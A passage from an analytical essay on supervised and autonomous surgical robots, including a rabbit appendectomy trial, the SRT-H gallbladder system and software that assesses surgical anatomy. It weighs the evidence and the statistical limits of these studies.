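Supervised autonomy can also place limits on a learned policy. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix and tested it on living animals under a surgeon's supervision. Several members of the team belong to Rosota, a Seoul company that may have a commercial interest in the result.

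Surgical policies usually learn from recordings made on a robot. Yee and colleagues instead attached a small sensor unit to ordinary hand-held instruments to record each instrument's rotation, tilt, depth and jaw opening. The surgeon then performed the procedure repeatedly on four live rabbits. After discarding faulty recordings, the team had 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes.

The training data was less varied than the figure of 849 demonstrations suggests. On each rabbit, the surgeon rehearsed the cut several times with the current off, then cut through the appendix once in a final recording. The demonstrations therefore show four appendixes and at most four real cuts.

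The team had earlier compared 31 designs for the policy in a simulator built from images of a rabbit cadaver, with 16 attempts for each. The depth sensor in an early version of the recording unit lagged about a third of a second behind events. When the team trained the chosen design without correcting the sensors' delays, it lifted the appendix safely in 19% of attempts, down from 81%.

The uncorrected version also scored better on the usual offline test, which measures how closely a policy's output matches recorded movements. A hospital that asked only for that score would have preferred the worse policy. Anyone approving a learned robot for use needs to see it complete the task.

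In the trial, two robotic arms held a grasper and a dissector inside each of four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments and checked whether their starting position was within the range of the demonstrations. The surgeon then handed control to the policy, pressed a key to indicate the phase of the procedure, and could take back control at any time. The policy moved the grasper to the appendix, lifted it, brought up the dissector, closed the jaws and cut with an electric current (electrosurgery).

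The current could fire only if five conditions held:

- the policy's output for the current was above a set threshold;
- the policy had requested the current twice in a row;
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed;
- the system was armed;
- the operator's interlock permitted it.

These conditions make an accidental burst of current unlikely. None of them automatically tests whether the tissue in the jaws is the appendix, so the surgeon still had to judge that.

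The policy finished the task in three of the four animals, after controlling the instruments for 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds. Each time it needed only one complete attempt, during which the surgeon did not touch the instruments. The jaws were closed whenever the current was on. The instruments stayed within 0.84 millimetres of the point where they entered the body. The limit was 5 millimetres, which only people teleoperating the arms exceeded that day.

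In the fourth rabbit, the arm stopped before the policy could control it. A robotic arm can hold an instrument in the same place with its joints bent in different ways, and the left arm's joints were awkwardly bent when the surgeon handed it over. A separate program that enforces joint limits stopped the arm, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. Yee and colleagues attribute this to the controller, not the policy. That diagnosis is fair, but a hospital would use both, and the distinction would matter little to a patient whose operation stalled at hand-over.

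The check on the starting position was also less strict than it sounds. All six readings were within the range of the demonstrations in the first rabbit, but only four were in each of the second and third, and the policy still succeeded. It may tolerate some deviation, or the two out-of-range readings may not have mattered much in those cases. Two animals are too few to tell.

All four rabbits survived the week of observation. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 30% to 95%, by the statistical method the team used for its simulator.

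### Why the surgeon had to choose the phase

The policy receives only the last 0.2 seconds of camera images and instrument positions, too little to show how far the procedure has got. Yee and colleagues therefore gave it an extra input naming one of four phases: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. They had planned for a second network, the phase predictor, to supply this input by working out the phase from the endoscope's video.

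The predictor failed on a rabbit cadaver before the team tried it on a live animal. Half the time it reached the cutting phase within about 10.6 seconds, and it could not go back because the team had designed its output to move only forwards. In the live rabbits, the surgeon chose the phase instead. The predictor's output matched the surgeon's choice at 24.6% of the control steps, about the rate expected from picking among four phases at random. Yee and colleagues attribute the failure to distribution shift, because the endoscope used in the trial produced different images from those the predictor was trained on.

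Relying on the predictor would probably have made the operations fail. When the simulator supplied the correct phase, the chosen policy lifted the appendix and closed the cutting jaws on it safely in 81% of attempts. When a predictor trained on video of the demonstrations supplied the phase, the policy succeeded in 25%.

The keypress corrected only part of the problem. The policy also receives estimates of how much of the current phase has passed and how soon the next will begin, and these still came from the predictor. The policy nevertheless finished three operations.

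This result is encouraging for supporters of supervised autonomy. The learned movements carried over to new animals even though the software's estimate of the phase did not, and a person could make up for that failure by pressing a key. The surgeon still decided when to cut.

The decision was easy, though, because the phases always came in the same order, the appendixes were presumably healthy, and nobody had to consider a bail-out. A surgeon removing an inflamed human appendix may find it stuck to the bowel or already burst, and none of the four phases would cover what to do next. The trial shows that a surgeon can direct a learned policy through a fixed sequence, but not that the two can handle an operation that departs from it. Other engineers have gone further with SRT-H, a system that let software choose the steps when it worked on pig gallbladders outside the body.

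### What a surgeon may lose by supervising

Surgeons who prefer to control the instruments themselves can object that a supervisor loses the feel of the case. A surgeon who takes over after half an hour of watching must then learn how easily this patient's tissue tears, possibly when something has already gone wrong.

STAR's design gives this objection some support. The operator corrected the robot's aim through a computer interface and watched a flat picture instead of a three-dimensional one like the da Vinci's, because Saeidi and colleagues considered a flat picture sufficient for supervision. Moving from operating to supervising therefore took away information as well as the controls, although supervised autonomy does not require this, since engineers could give a supervisor the three-dimensional picture.

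Defenders of this view can reply that a surgeon has little time to lose track of the case during a short step. In the rabbit trial, the surgeon placed the instruments immediately before giving up control, which lasted at most 34 seconds. A surgeon who delegates only steps this short handles the tissue before and after each one.

This is a good reply for short steps, but it limits how useful the robot can be. With STAR, the operator spent about ten minutes per pig supervising, in addition to planning, and was hardly free to do anything else. If a robot dissected for an hour, the surgeon would save more effort but would need another way to stay informed. Taylor's requirement of shared awareness would then be much harder to meet, because the surgeon would have to follow what the robot had found as well as what it was doing.

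Loss of skill is a problem that develops more slowly. Granados and colleagues expect that when software makes information available to everyone on the team, expertise will decline, leaving fewer specialists and more generalists. In another commentary on their article, Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi of Northwell Health call for safeguards so that surgeons can still develop the judgement they need to oversee autonomous systems.

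One such safeguard would be to have surgeons sew some of the joins themselves. If the robot sewed better, some patients would then receive a worse join so that their surgeon could keep up the skill. Hospitals already accept a similar tradeoff when trainees operate under supervision, so this seems more a harm to keep small than a reason to reject the arrangement.

Patients seem to want the surgeon to stay closely involved. All participants in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot did the operating. They wanted to know which parts the surgeon and the robot would each perform. They also raised the possibility that surgeons would rely on the robot too much, and it is harder for a hospital to guarantee a surgeon's attention than their presence.

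People can also rely too much or too little on software that advises on decisions. Granados and colleagues cite research in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone, especially on tasks that involved making decisions, though they did better than people working without AI. Granados and colleagues want more experiments in surgery. If the same pattern held there, it would be awkward for their own proposal, because a surgeon choosing from a ranked list of options might do better than a surgeon without one but still worse than the software alone.

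## The view that robots should take over some decisions

If software working alone chose better than a surgeon who consults it, some patients would have worse results when the surgeon had the final say. Engineers who want robots to decide more usually begin with smaller decisions. A robot that works for more than a few seconds has to make dozens of them, such as whether the last clip went on properly and which way to move if it didn't. If a surgeon had to approve each one, using the robot would have little advantage over the surgeon holding the instruments.

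Three of the best-known advocates are Axel Krieger, a mechanical engineer at Johns Hopkins University; Ji Woong (Brian) Kim, who led the gallbladder experiment in Krieger's group; and Michael Yip, a roboticist at UC San Diego, where surgeons operated on the two pigs through a humanoid. Krieger and Kim wrote a review, *Will your next surgeon be a robot?*, with Samuel Schmidgall, who also worked on the gallbladder robot, and Justin Opfermann, who worked on STAR, the robot that sewed pig intestine. SurgRob's *Article intro* (2025) lists the review among the articles in an issue of *Science Robotics*. Most of the people arguing for autonomy build the robots themselves, so they know the technology well and have reasons to be hopeful about it.

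When the host of Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) asked Krieger whether a surgeon would still supervise, he answered, "Always surgeon supervision."

### Why hand over decisions at all

The most common argument is that there are too few surgeons. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. Krieger expects each surgeon's caseload to double within ten years as the population ages. He would like a surgeon who is tired late in the day to be able to watch the robot do part of an operation.

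UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now* summarises Yip's case, which starts from the same problem: surgeries take longer to schedule, hospitals cancel more of them, and doctors burn out. He thinks today's surgical robots can't solve this because they are costly, specialised and usable only by highly trained physicians. A humanoid could hold an ultrasound probe or pass instruments. According to ScienceBlog's *Robot Surgeons Learn Like Residents* (2025), Yip also argues that a robot with human-like arms and hands could draw on the huge datasets that already train industrial robots. That seems plausible for fetching and holding things, but it is less clear how much those datasets would help a robot learn to handle tissue that can tear.

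The second argument is that letting robots make some decisions could improve the quality of surgery. The abstract for a Duke University talk, *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2025), attributes long procedures and variable outcomes to the need for surgeons to control every motion. Some surgeons cause fewer bile duct injuries than others. A hospital can't copy its best surgeon, but it could install the same policy on every robot it owns, along with any flaw in that policy.

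Robots might also work where surgeons can't. A surgeon can teleoperate from another city, but the signal takes time to travel. UC San Diego says the humanoid team is still reducing this delay as it explores operations in remote communities. A robot that could correct a missed clip by itself would not have to wait for the signal.

Some surgical targets are too small for even a steady hand. Quast's *No Hands on Deck* describes ARISE, a Chinese robot that injects under the retina and into its veins. Its developers reported success in every trial on pig eyes and live animals, with positioning errors about 80% smaller than by hand and 55% smaller than with teleoperation. This is good evidence that the robot is precise, but not that it can decide whether an eye needs the injection.

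Finally, robots that learn from recorded operations can improve as people record more of them. Kim told Ars Technica that earlier automated systems resembled the robot arms that weld cars, because they were programmed to make exact movements. Engineers have to write more code to extend such a system. Krieger says his group's framework could instead learn other procedures from new data.

Krieger also hopes robots will do some things better than an expert. To judge where a tumour ends, the surgeon removing it has to combine a scan from before the operation with the live picture, largely in their head. Krieger's group is working on a robot that combines the two. This is the most ambitious part of the argument because the robot would improve the decision as well as save effort, but he described it as a goal.

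### How SRT-H works

The main evidence for this view is the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, which Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented in *SRT-H*. The team, from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical, used a research version of the da Vinci robot to clip and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders.

This stage is divided into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then places three clips on the left-hand tube, usually the cystic duct, and cuts it, returning to a starting position after each action. It then does the same on the right-hand tube, usually the artery.

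One learned program, the high-level policy or planner, picks the instruction. Another, the low-level policy, turns that instruction into motion. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains the cycle in some detail:

1. Every three seconds, the planner takes in the five latest pictures from the endoscope.
2. It produces a task instruction in plain English, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a flag that is true or false and, where needed, a corrective instruction, such as moving the right gripper away from the viewer.
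3. If the flag is false, the low-level policy receives the task instruction. If the flag is true, it receives the correction instead.
4. The low-level policy combines that one instruction with pictures from the endoscope and from two small cameras on the instruments, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.
5. When the robot needs a fresh clip or a different tool, it pauses and a person supplies it.

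In one of the team's videos, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once. The planner corrects it, and the applier closes on only one. The planner's instructions are ordinary phrases, so a person watching can read what the robot is about to do and overrule it by voice or touchscreen, as ZME Science reports.

The corrections depend on training recordings that, unusually, include missed grasps and the recoveries that follow. Without them, the policy would have nothing to imitate after a miss. The team expected small errors to add up over a long procedure, and the *SRT-H* project page argues for building systems that recover from non-critical mistakes instead of trying to prevent all of them.

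The people recording the demonstrations therefore deliberately put the robot into bad positions, with the gripper misaligned or the grasp missed, and then showed how to recover and finish the task. In training, the flag was true for these recordings and false for the ordinary ones. Krieger described the job as becoming "a bit of a robot whisperer", because the team had to guess how the robot would fail and record the remedy in advance. The weakness of this method is that the team couldn't record remedies for failures they didn't anticipate.

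Hansen and colleagues count 13,188 ordinary and about 5,155 recovery demonstrations, from 34 gallbladders and roughly 20 hours of recording. (Two news accounts give about 16,000 in total.) As in the rabbit study, the data are less varied than the total suggests, because the team recorded each task many times on the same organ. The roughly 18,000 demonstrations cover only 34 anatomies. To repeat a task, the team used clips that didn't latch and scissors that didn't quite close. They made real cuts only in the last repetition and edited the motion data for the others afterwards so that the scissors appeared to shut.

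Krieger and several news reports describe the robot as learning from expert surgeons. According to Hansen and colleagues, two research assistants without clinical jobs recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them, and one of them made about 94% of the recordings. This probably matters little for placing clips in a fixed pattern, but it means the demonstrations contain hardly any surgical judgement for a robot to learn.

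### Eight gallbladders out of eight

The team then ran SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each, and people intervened only to reload clips and change tools. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. Each run took just over five minutes, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*.

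In a small comparison, SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. Krieger said the team ran the robot slowly on purpose, to leave time to step in. The comparison is weak evidence of which would do better on a patient, because it involved only one surgeon and used instruments altered so that neither the robot nor the surgeon clipped or cut anything.

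The planner gave the right next step 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time, and the right correction, from 18 possible motions, 70% of the time. It plans about 100 times in a five-minute run. If those rates held during the runs, it would have named the wrong step about three times per organ and set the wrong flag about five times. The robot still finished, presumably because most of these errors were harmless and the next output came three seconds later. That is soon enough to reverse a wrong nudge, but a cut can't be reversed.

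Eight successes are also a small sample. If the true success rate were only 63%, the robot would still succeed on all eight organs about 2.5% of the time (0.63⁸), which is the cut-off for a two-sided 95% interval. The result is therefore compatible with a robot that fails on more than a third of organs. Counting the 136 completed tasks instead would make the result look stronger, but tasks on the same organ are not independent tests. To show by the same method that its success rate is above 99%, the robot would need 367 successes in a row. Even that would not establish that it is as safe as surgeons, who injure a major bile duct in fewer than 1% of operations.

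Kim told Fierce Biotech that AI models "can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy" (*Johns Hopkins' AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*). A test on eight organs is too small to support that claim, but it shows that a learned system can complete a long sequence of steps without help, which was previously in doubt.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) reports a later test of the SRT-H policy, with more mixed results. Its developers ran the policy on a real robot and in a learned simulator, which generates video of what would happen as the robot moves. They used nine pig organs kept out of training and three of the tasks: placing the first clip, placing the third clip and cutting the duct. In some simulated failures, the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube. Such failures could come from errors in the simulator, but success rates in simulation and reality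 were almost identical, which suggests that the real robot didn't succeed every time either.

Kim and colleagues also tested SRT-H with parts removed to see which ones mattered. They tried it without corrective instructions, without the instrument cameras, without the planner's extra round of training on situations that arose while the robot was running, and as a single program with no planner. They compared success, duration and recovery from bad positions, and concluded that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering. This fits how the system works, since a single program would have no separate part for detecting that something had gone wrong.

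In another trial, the team put red dye on the tissue to imitate blood. SRT-H had not been trained on tissue that looked like this, but the team reported that it still performed well. This result shows that the policy tolerates a change of colour. Real blood also pools and hides the duct, and the bleeding continues until somebody finds the source. It may also be a reason to stop.

### Which decisions the software made

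Krieger told *The Guardian*, as quoted by ZME Science, that the robot had done "really a full procedure". He was more exact on Science Friday, where he said that gallbladder removal has three large parts and that the robot did the second. People had made most of the decisions before the robot started.

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Whether to operate | The research team |
| Where to dissect, and whether the anatomy is clear enough to cut | People, before the robot started |
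| How many clips to place, and in what order | The research team, in the fixed list of 17 tasks |
| Which of the 17 tasks comes next | The planner |
| Whether a movement has missed, and how to correct it | The planner |
| What path the instruments take | The low-level policy |
| Whether to abandon the plan | People only |

The second row matters most for patients. Before recording, people dissected the organs until they had the critical view of safety. They discarded about 10% of the organs because the artery crossed the duct, branched or was otherwise abnormal. Hansen and colleagues do not say whether the same rule applied to the eight test organs. Either way, the instructions refer to a left tube and a right tube, so the robot never had to identify the cystic duct. Most of the injuries that Way and colleagues analysed happened because the common duct was mistaken for the cystic duct, and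 nobody has tested whether SRT-H can tell the two apart.

The planner also could not have chosen a bail-out procedure. Its 17 tasks are all grasping, clipping, cutting or returning to the start, and its corrections are small movements of an instrument. If the tissue had been too inflamed to clip, the planner would have had no instruction for stopping and draining the gallbladder instead, so a person had to keep that possibility in mind.

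The planner kept track of its place in a known sequence and detected small misses. This is still an advance on the rabbit trial, in which the surgeon had to tell the system which phase the operation was in. However, SRT-H had an easier view. One robotic arm held the gallbladder almost upright throughout, the endoscope stayed in one position, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out. The organs didn't bleed or move with breathing. The instrument cameras that helped the low-level policy judge depth are currently too bulky to pass through keyhole ports.

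ZME Science places SRT-H at level 4. Level 2 seems closer, because SRT-H carried out a specific stage that people had planned and were watching, and it made no medical decisions.

### Toumai and other work on living animals

Shanghai MicroPort MedBot has announced an operation on a living animal, which would answer some of these doubts. The company says that on 24 December 2025 its Toumai robot, controlled by an AI model called Neuron, removed the gallbladder of a pig weighing about 30 kilograms. It also says the robot closed and cut the duct by itself, completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt, and adjusted its movements to finish the rest. The company trained Neuron on 23,000 surgical videos.

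If that is accurate, Toumai has operated despite breathing and blood flow, which were absent from SRT-H's tests. But Quast noted in early 2026 that no peer-reviewed paper had appeared, and none seems to have appeared since. The 88% is hard to interpret without the number of steps, because it could mean 15 out of 17 or 44 out of 50. The public accounts also omit what counted as a step, which steps failed at first, and how the pig fared afterwards.

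It is also unclear how Neuron learned from video to move instruments. Hansen and colleagues point out that ordinary surgical video lacks the instrument-motion data a robot needs for training. Other teams have tried to estimate the motion from the images, but their position errors were 6 to 12 millimetres, according to Yee and colleagues, which is large for work near a bile duct. MicroPort may have recorded the motion separately or found a better method.

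The company was fairly cautious. According to Al-Ahed News, an Arabic-language outlet, it said that surgeons supervised throughout and could intervene at any time, that the trial was not evidence of safety or effectiveness in humans, and that no regulator had approved the system for autonomous surgery on people. Toumai won clearance in the European Union in June 2026, but for the teleoperated robot (Chen, 2026, *Milestones for China’s medical AI as robot wins EU nod*).

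The live-animal work with published details is narrower. Yee and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Long and co-authors, who trained policies in a simulator and then used them in a live animal to hold back tissue, pick up gauze and place clips. ARISE made injections, and the rabbit robot followed a sequence that a surgeon directed. None of these experiments tested MicroPort's claim that software can decide how to proceed through several stages of an operation on a living animal.

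Krieger said in July 2025 that his group planned to test the robot on live pigs next, then run a first study in humans if it proved safe. No results from either seem to have been published. John McGrath, who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee, called the SRT-H results impressive but thought clinical use was still years away.

### Whether this would relieve the shortage

Like STAR, SRT-H needs a surgeon to watch it, so it would not free that surgeon for other work. At the speed of the 2025 trial, it would take more of the surgeon's time than clipping by hand, and someone would also have to load the clips. Engineers could run it faster, and watching may be less tiring than operating, but one surgeon could still treat only about the same number of patients in a day.

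ScienceBlog lists a later stage, "eyes-off/hands-off", in which the robot works independently while a physician stands by. One surgeon could then cover several operating rooms, which would greatly strengthen the argument based on the shortage of surgeons. The robot would also have to recognise when to call for help. The SRT-H team is considering uncertainty estimates to flag when the system might be confused.

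The hardest case is a remote place where patients would otherwise get no operation. A robot somewhat worse than a good surgeon could still help them a lot, but if it stopped halfway through removing an inflamed gallbladder, nobody nearby could open the abdomen and finish. A distant supervisor could tell the robot to stop, and perhaps steer it, but could not take over by hand. The robot would therefore need to be able to choose and carry out a bail-out procedure itself, which is well beyond what SRT-H attempted.

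Krieger's forecast for the next few years is more modest. He expects robots to move the camera by themselves, which the FDA has already allowed in one system, and then perhaps to handle suction and hold tissue. He compares these features to brake assist and parking assist in cars. Yip complains that many communities can't staff a surgical team. Because these are mostly an assistant's jobs, automating them would help fill those teams sooner than it would make up for missing surgeons.

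## Whether software can choose between surgical options

Choosing a bail-out and carrying one out are separate jobs. Software could recommend removing part of the gallbladder while a surgeon does the whole operation by hand, or a surgeon could decide on a partial removal and have a robot perform it. For robots to take over the larger decisions, they need software that chooses at least as well as a surgeon, no matter how well they sew or clip.

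Choosing between surgical options involves assessing the situation (for example, working out which tube is the cystic duct), predicting what each option would lead to, and judging how good those outcomes would be for this patient. Software may do one of these well and another badly, and most of the research so far is about the first.

The third part is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a surgeon finds a badly inflamed gallbladder and has two options, with these invented risks:

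| Outcome | Partial removal by keyhole surgery | Complete removal by open surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Bile leak that needs another procedure | 20% | 5% |
| Slow recovery from the wound | 10% | 40% |

Two patients have the same anatomy and face the same risks. The first lives four hours from a hospital and rates the harm of a leak at 10 points and a slow recovery at 2. Her expected harm, which is the points multiplied by the probabilities, is 2.2 for the partial removal (0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 2) and 1.3 for the open operation, so the open operation is better for her. The second patient lives next to the hospital but earns nothing while he can't lift things. He rates a leak at 3 points and a slow recovery at 4. His expected harm is 1.0 for the partial removal and 1.75 for the open operation, so the partial removal is better for him. With these risks, open surgery is the better choice only for people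 who mind a leak more than twice as much as a slow recovery.

Treatments for the same disease can cause different kinds of lasting harm. HealthDay's *American College of Surgeons, Sept. 26-29* (2026) summarises a study that found this with radiation and surgery for prostate cancer. The researchers took the finding as a reason to fit the treatment to the individual.

Records of other people's operations can't show how much a patient values each possible outcome. Someone has to ask the patient before the operation, and software could do that as well as a surgeon. It might also follow the answers more faithfully than a cautious surgeon would.

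### Reading the anatomy

Researchers often test software on the critical view of safety because it consists of three criteria that an expert can check on a video. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) describes a program that assesses these criteria during the operation. Its developers trained and tested it on 377 videos from 17 hospitals, and it judged the three criteria correctly 91%, 86% and 73% of the time. If those figures come from the same images, the program judged all three correctly on at least 50% and at most 73% of them.

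The developers also report the macro-average F1 score, which gives a rare answer as much weight as a common one. The program scored lower on this measure, at 0.72, 0.67 and 0.70. The drop from 0.91 to 0.72 on the first criterion suggests that one answer was much more common than the other in the test videos. If nine views in ten failed a criterion, a program that always answered "not met" would be 90% accurate but would miss every view that met it.

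The developers then installed SurgSmart in the operating rooms of three hospitals and collected videos from May to October 2024. Scores for the critical view rose, and 15 of the 18 surgeons who used the program improved. Since this was a before-and-after comparison, some of the improvement may have come from surgeons knowing somebody would score their videos. The comparison also can't directly show whether the program reduces injuries, which are too rare for 18 surgeons to show a change in six months.

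Other live tests seem to have gone better. *The digital scalpel*, a 2026 article on surgical technology, cites a series of planned gallbladder removals in which software agreed with expert assessors about the view in every case. In a second study, the software confirmed the view whenever surgeons had obtained it, and never when inflammation or distorted anatomy had prevented them from doing so.

Withholding confirmation is the safe response to an inflamed gallbladder, but it is weak evidence that the software interpreted the image correctly, because a program that couldn't interpret the image at all would also withhold confirmation. According to the article, almost all the evidence comes from planned operations at single hospitals on largely uninflamed gallbladders, where a good surgeon least needs help.

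The live studies are also small, and in some of them the surgeon never saw the output. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes two studies that displayed anatomical landmarks to the surgeon, in 10 and 20 operations. It also describes a program called SurgFlow, which processed three operations without showing the surgeon its predictions. In 2023, Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues showed in *Early-stage clinical evaluation of real-time artificial intelligence assistance for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* that several programs could run at once in an operating room, but they did not measure whether the programs helped surgeons make better choices.

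BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists a randomised trial that tests two programs together during live operations. GoNoGoNet colours the tissue green where dissection is safe and red where it isn't, while DeepCVS gives written feedback on the critical view. According to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registry entry, surgeons can switch either program off, and the main outcome is a rating by experts who don't know which operations had the guidance. That design would deal with the main weakness of the SurgSmart comparison, although its main outcome is still expert ratings rather than injuries.

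When the gallbladder is too inflamed for the surgeon to obtain the view, marking a zone to avoid may be more useful than assessing the view. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 73 videos to highlight an "alert zone" below a line between landmarks on the liver, where the main bile duct runs. The program also marks the surface of the gallbladder, which surgeons should follow as they dissect. A surgeon could use both markings before identifying the cystic duct, if the landmarks were visible.

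Drawing the borders of tissue is still difficult for software. A letter from August 2026, *Reply to: Surgical scene understanding*, collects published results for commercial systems, including Eureka X, which colours anatomy on the surgeon's screen. In 150 videos of groin hernia repairs, the overlap between its markings and the reference markings averaged 0.24 for nerves and 0.50 for the vas deferens, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Small errors lower the score sharply for thin structures, so a marking that runs a millimetre to one side of a nerve may score close to zero and still warn the surgeon. The same error would be much more serious if a robot used the marking to decide where to cut.

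Software also can't be more reliable than the judgements it learns from. SAGES's *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) says laboratories previously trained their programs on inconsistent labels, often from few annotators or from non-experts. A 90% score at one laboratory could therefore mean something different from the same score at another. In response, SAGES had experts label a shared set of videos and held a competition using them. Thirteen teams entered, and *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (2025) reports improvements in accuracy, in how well a program's stated confidence matched its results, and in how well it performed on varied videos.

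General-purpose AI models, which can answer questions about pictures without surgical training, have been less convincing. *Vision-language models for automated video analysis and documentation in laparoscopic surgery* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 on recordings of 15 gallbladder and 15 appendix removals. Both models reliably recognised objects and named the operation, but they were weaker at grading the disease and describing the steps accurately, which a surgeon would need more. On tests that included the critical view, their successors GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro still did worse than a model trained for surgery.

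One reason may be the shortage of labelled surgical video. *How to Train a Surgeon?* (Maier, 2026) describes a new benchmark, SurgKnowBench, whose creators also test whether a general-purpose model improves when it can consult a library, as a trainee would. If that works, a model might learn to recognise some rare anatomy from a textbook, without hundreds of recordings.

### Why past operations mislead

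Even software that read the anatomy perfectly would have to predict the outcome of each option. It could compare the outcomes of earlier patients, but surgeons chose those patients' operations based partly on their condition, which can distort the comparison through what statisticians call confounding by indication. If surgeons reserve partial removal for the worst gallbladders, patients who have it will do badly partly because they were worse off to begin with.

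It can even make the better option look worse. Here are invented complication figures for 200 patients:

| Gallbladder | Partial removal | Complete removal |
|---|---|---|
| Severely inflamed | 24 of 80 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mildly inflamed | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 25 of 100 (25%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Partial removal is safer for both severe and milder cases, but it has more complications overall because surgeons used it mostly on severe cases. Software that learned only from the overall complication rates would recommend the wrong operation to everyone.

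The same doubt applies to the Dutch comparison of partial removal with conversion to open surgery. It also applies to a finding that HealthDay reports from the same surgeons' meeting, that patients with appendicitis who had the appendix removed later developed less colorectal cancer than those who took antibiotics alone. Removing the appendix may protect against the cancer, or doctors may have given antibiotics to patients already at higher risk of it.

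When the record includes how severe the inflammation was, software can compare patients with similar severity, as the first two rows of the table do. But surgeons also act on factors that nobody records, such as how easily the tissue tears or how the patient's heart has coped over the last hour, and software can't adjust for these.

Surgeons' written reports are also often wrong. Newsmax's *AI Tops Surgeons in Writing Post-Op Reports* (2025) covers a study of 158 robotic prostate removals in which reviewers compared surgeons' reports with the video. They found discrepancies in 53% of the reports, and in 27% the discrepancies could have affected the patient's later care. For reports that software assembled from prepared text after recognising the steps on the video, the figures were 29% and 13%.

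Having software extract the facts from video could be a partial remedy. *Computer Vision-Based Retrieval of Steps and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Sui, Egeland and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds errors in recordings of gallbladder removals. The errors it found were related to both the severity of the disease and the surgeon's skill. An analysis that ignored severity would therefore blame some surgeons and techniques for errors that reflected how severe the disease was. Video would still not record how the tissue felt.

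A different problem arises when software learns to copy a surgeon's choices. *Predicting future surgical steps during MCA aneurysm clipping using a multimodal transformer* (On, Tangsrivimol and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 25 brain operations to predict the surgeon's next step. One neurosurgeon performed all 25, and none involved complications, so the program had no examples from which to learn when a complication should change the plan. A perfect score would show that the program could predict this surgeon's steps in uncomplicated operations, but not whether another step would have been better.

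Janus AI, a tool from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, doesn't recommend an approach. According to The National's *UAE researchers win award for AI tool that helps surgeons during operations* (2026), it would let a surgeon call up 30-second clips from three earlier operations at the same stage and compare the approaches. It isn't ready for live operations. The professor who oversaw it describes the clips as showing successful procedures, which seems natural for teaching but leaves out part of what a surgeon would need in order to choose. If a manoeuvre worked in three operations and tore the duct in a fourth, the surgeon would see only the three successes.

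Predicting how a patient will fare after a given operation is easier than choosing between treatments, and software already does it in several fields. *Artificial Intelligence as the Ultimate Operative Assistant* (2026), a review, cites models that estimate before surgery the risk of death, stroke and other complications. Cedars-Sinai's *AI System Reads Surgical Videos to Predict Patient Recovery* reports that software working from videos of prostate surgery could match human experts' annotations in forecasting recovery. These forecasts can help a patient decide whether to accept an operation's risks. But choosing between surgery and radiation requires comparing the same patient's likely results under each, and these forecasts cover only surgery.

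Small errors in the difference can change which operation is better. In the first table, if the true risk of a leak after partial removal were 10% instead of 20%, the expected harm for the woman who lives far from a hospital would fall from 2.2 to 1.2. That is slightly below the 1.3 for open surgery, so partial removal would be the better choice for her, even though her anatomy and preferences are the same.

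Randomised trials avoid the problem by assigning options at random, but for rare injuries they have to be very large. Researchers can sometimes use natural variation instead. For example, one surgeon on the night rota may usually convert to open surgery, while another usually removes part of the gallbladder. Patients who arrive on different nights should be similar, so researchers can compare their outcomes. But the surgeons won't be equally skilled, so any difference could still be partly due to the surgeon.

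### Advice before an operation and during one

Software is more likely to give good advice before an operation than during one. Surgeons have time to check its sources, much of the information is already in writing or on a scan, and the patient is awake to say what matters to them. Surgeons seem to have accepted software for some of this work. In December 2026 the American College of Surgeons (2026) announced that it would add its guidelines and checklists to OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions with citations. According to the announcement, most surgeons in the United States already use the service. Patricia Turner, who runs the College, said that surgeons must still work out what applies to the patient, consider all the options and take responsibility for the decision.

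Wide use doesn't show that the advice is good, and the quality of advice is hard to measure. One method is to give a model the written cases that go to a tumour board, the meeting at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment, and compare its recommendations with the board's. If the model agreed with the board in 90% of cases, that would show it can identify the usual treatment. In the other 10%, either could be right, so the disagreements couldn't all be counted as the model's errors. The test is also easier than giving advice in the operating room, because a doctor has already examined the patient, interpreted the scans and decided what to include in the summary.

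Guidelines also don't settle the cases where surgeons most want advice. For a severely inflamed gallbladder, a program that quoted Brunt and colleagues accurately would leave the choice between keyhole and open surgery to the surgeon. To recommend one, it would need the surgeon's own results with each operation. A hospital could supply those, although many surgeons will have done too few partial removals for the figures to be reliable.

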